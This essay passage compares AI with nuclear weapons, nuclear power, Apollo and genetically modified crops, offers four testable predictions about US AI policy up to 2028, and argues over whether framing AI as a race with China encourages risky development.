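
Like atomic weapons, AI has a named rival and could have global consequences. Its data centres are more like nuclear power stations, in that they meet local opposition. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Gallup finding from the spring of 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also describes strong local opposition to the businessman Kevin O'Leary's plans for one in Box Elder County, Utah. But stopping a data centre,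 unlike stopping a reactor, may only move the danger elsewhere.

Apollo is the weakest match for AI, though both involve a named rival and very high spending. Most Americans had little reason to fight for or against the Moon landings, whereas people have reasons to fight both for and against AI.

Genetically modified crops are a useful comparison because profit was enough to spread them across the Americas, without any race between governments. AI has no equivalent of the European supermarkets that refused to stock these crops, since millions of people have chosen to use AI themselves and would notice if it disappeared.

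### Four predictions

Each of the four views implies a testable prediction about AI. The dates and thresholds here are judgements, but readers can use them to check later whether a prediction failed.

**Public fear restrains technology.** By the end of 2028, at least five US states will have imposed statewide pauses of six months or more on large new data centres. This prediction depends on harm being visible and local, as it was with reactors and fallout. Governors had imposed or promised a pause in nine states by December 2026, so the prediction will fail if about half of those governors back down or lose in court. Even if it comes true, it will show only that fear can stop data centres from being built, which doesn't establish that fear has slowed AI.

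**Fear of a rival speeds up development.** The United States sees China as its rival, so it will not give officials legal power to block or delay the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2028 unless China has accepted a similar limit. When the industry called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster*. The prediction would be wrong if Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposed without waiting for China. If the prediction holds, that would be weaker evidence, since Congress often fails to pass laws for unrelated reasons. Trump has also eased controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government driven only by fear of its rival would be unlikely to do.

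**Leaders decide and invoke the public.** The next time the US government makes a company withdraw or delay an advanced model, it will act before the public knows about the danger, and will then say that it acted to protect the public. Because a handful of companies own the strongest models, an official can restrict a model by ordering one company to act, without needing a popular campaign first. The precedent is the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The prediction will be wrong if officials act only after an incident has caused a public outcry.

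**National projects unite people.** In June 2026, Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share will fall below 45 per cent by the end of 2028 as the Genesis Mission and similar programmes produce results. Daily use will drive this change. Most Americans could only watch Apollo, but they can use AI themselves and might come to feel part of a national effort.

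Pride in AI by 2028 looks like the least likely of the four predictions to come true. Young adults use AI more than older people do, but are also more likely to call it bad for society. Private companies take most of the profit, so Americans may not regard AI's successes as their own. Approval of Apollo rose mainly after the country had stopped paying for it, so 2028 may be too early for pride in AI even if it comes eventually.

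### Whether so few cases can support a forecast

The comparison table has seven features and only four older technologies, so it is easy to find an explanation for any result. Apollo reached its goal while American nuclear power stalled, perhaps because Apollo had a named rival, did little local harm, was owned by the government, or had sites that nobody tried to block. The two cases are consistent with all of these explanations.

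A pattern that holds in four cases out of four may still fail for many other technologies. If it held for 70 per cent of all technologies, the chance of it holding in four randomly chosen cases would be about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). These cases are even weaker evidence because they were not chosen at random and are famous and overlapping. For example, many people feared reactors partly because they already feared the bomb.

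Researchers who use nuclear history know its limits as evidence. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about relying on a single case, and another scholar's point that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Adding cases helps only if researchers also include failed attempts at restraint.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The near-absence of genetically modified crops from European fields counts against the claim that a profitable technology always spreads everywhere, and their success in the Americas counts against the claim that technologies spread only when governments race. Cases with good records can also show how a decision came about, as the private remarks of Dulles and Eisenhower do. Such cases can suggest what to look for in AI, but they can't support reliable odds. The four predictions are best used to find out which view is failing.

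### Whether the comparison encourages a race

A more practical objection is that talk of a new Manhattan Project could help start one. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. If officials believe that losing the race would be ruinous, almost any risk seems worth taking. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI.

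This reasoning could also weaken safety standards outside the armed forces. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that military engineering standards often set precedents for civilian systems. If a government accepts a higher risk of failure in the name of national security, the same unreliable technology may end up in the infrastructure that security depends on, which the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

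Companies have also promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead. The head of Scale AI, a company that has sought military work, published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War" the day after his inauguration in 2025. Others have used the same argument to ask for lighter regulation.

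It is hard to show that comparing AI with the nuclear and Apollo programmes changed what governments did. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also improved enormously in those years, which could explain the increase. GovAI's 2018 experiment did not settle whether race framing changes public opinion. The comparison may matter more to officials than to voters, or officials may use it to justify what they already want. In either case, the Energy Department could keep making the comparison even if historians stopped.

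A better response is to tell more of the history. *Are you really in a race?* draws its lessons from the false alarms over the German bomb and the missile gap. It advises experts to find out whether the other side is really racing, to be careful when governments insist on secrecy, and not to give up their influence too early. Levin and Maas also considered whether publishing their signs of a runway might be dangerous, and decided that open discussion was safer than leaving governments to guess in secret.

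Governments now have better information about their rivals than Roosevelt's administration had about Germany. US companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, according to Foreign Affairs. These estimates are public and anyone can dispute them, but they do not show how close the race is, because a company can make up for a shortage of chips with better methods or by copying others.
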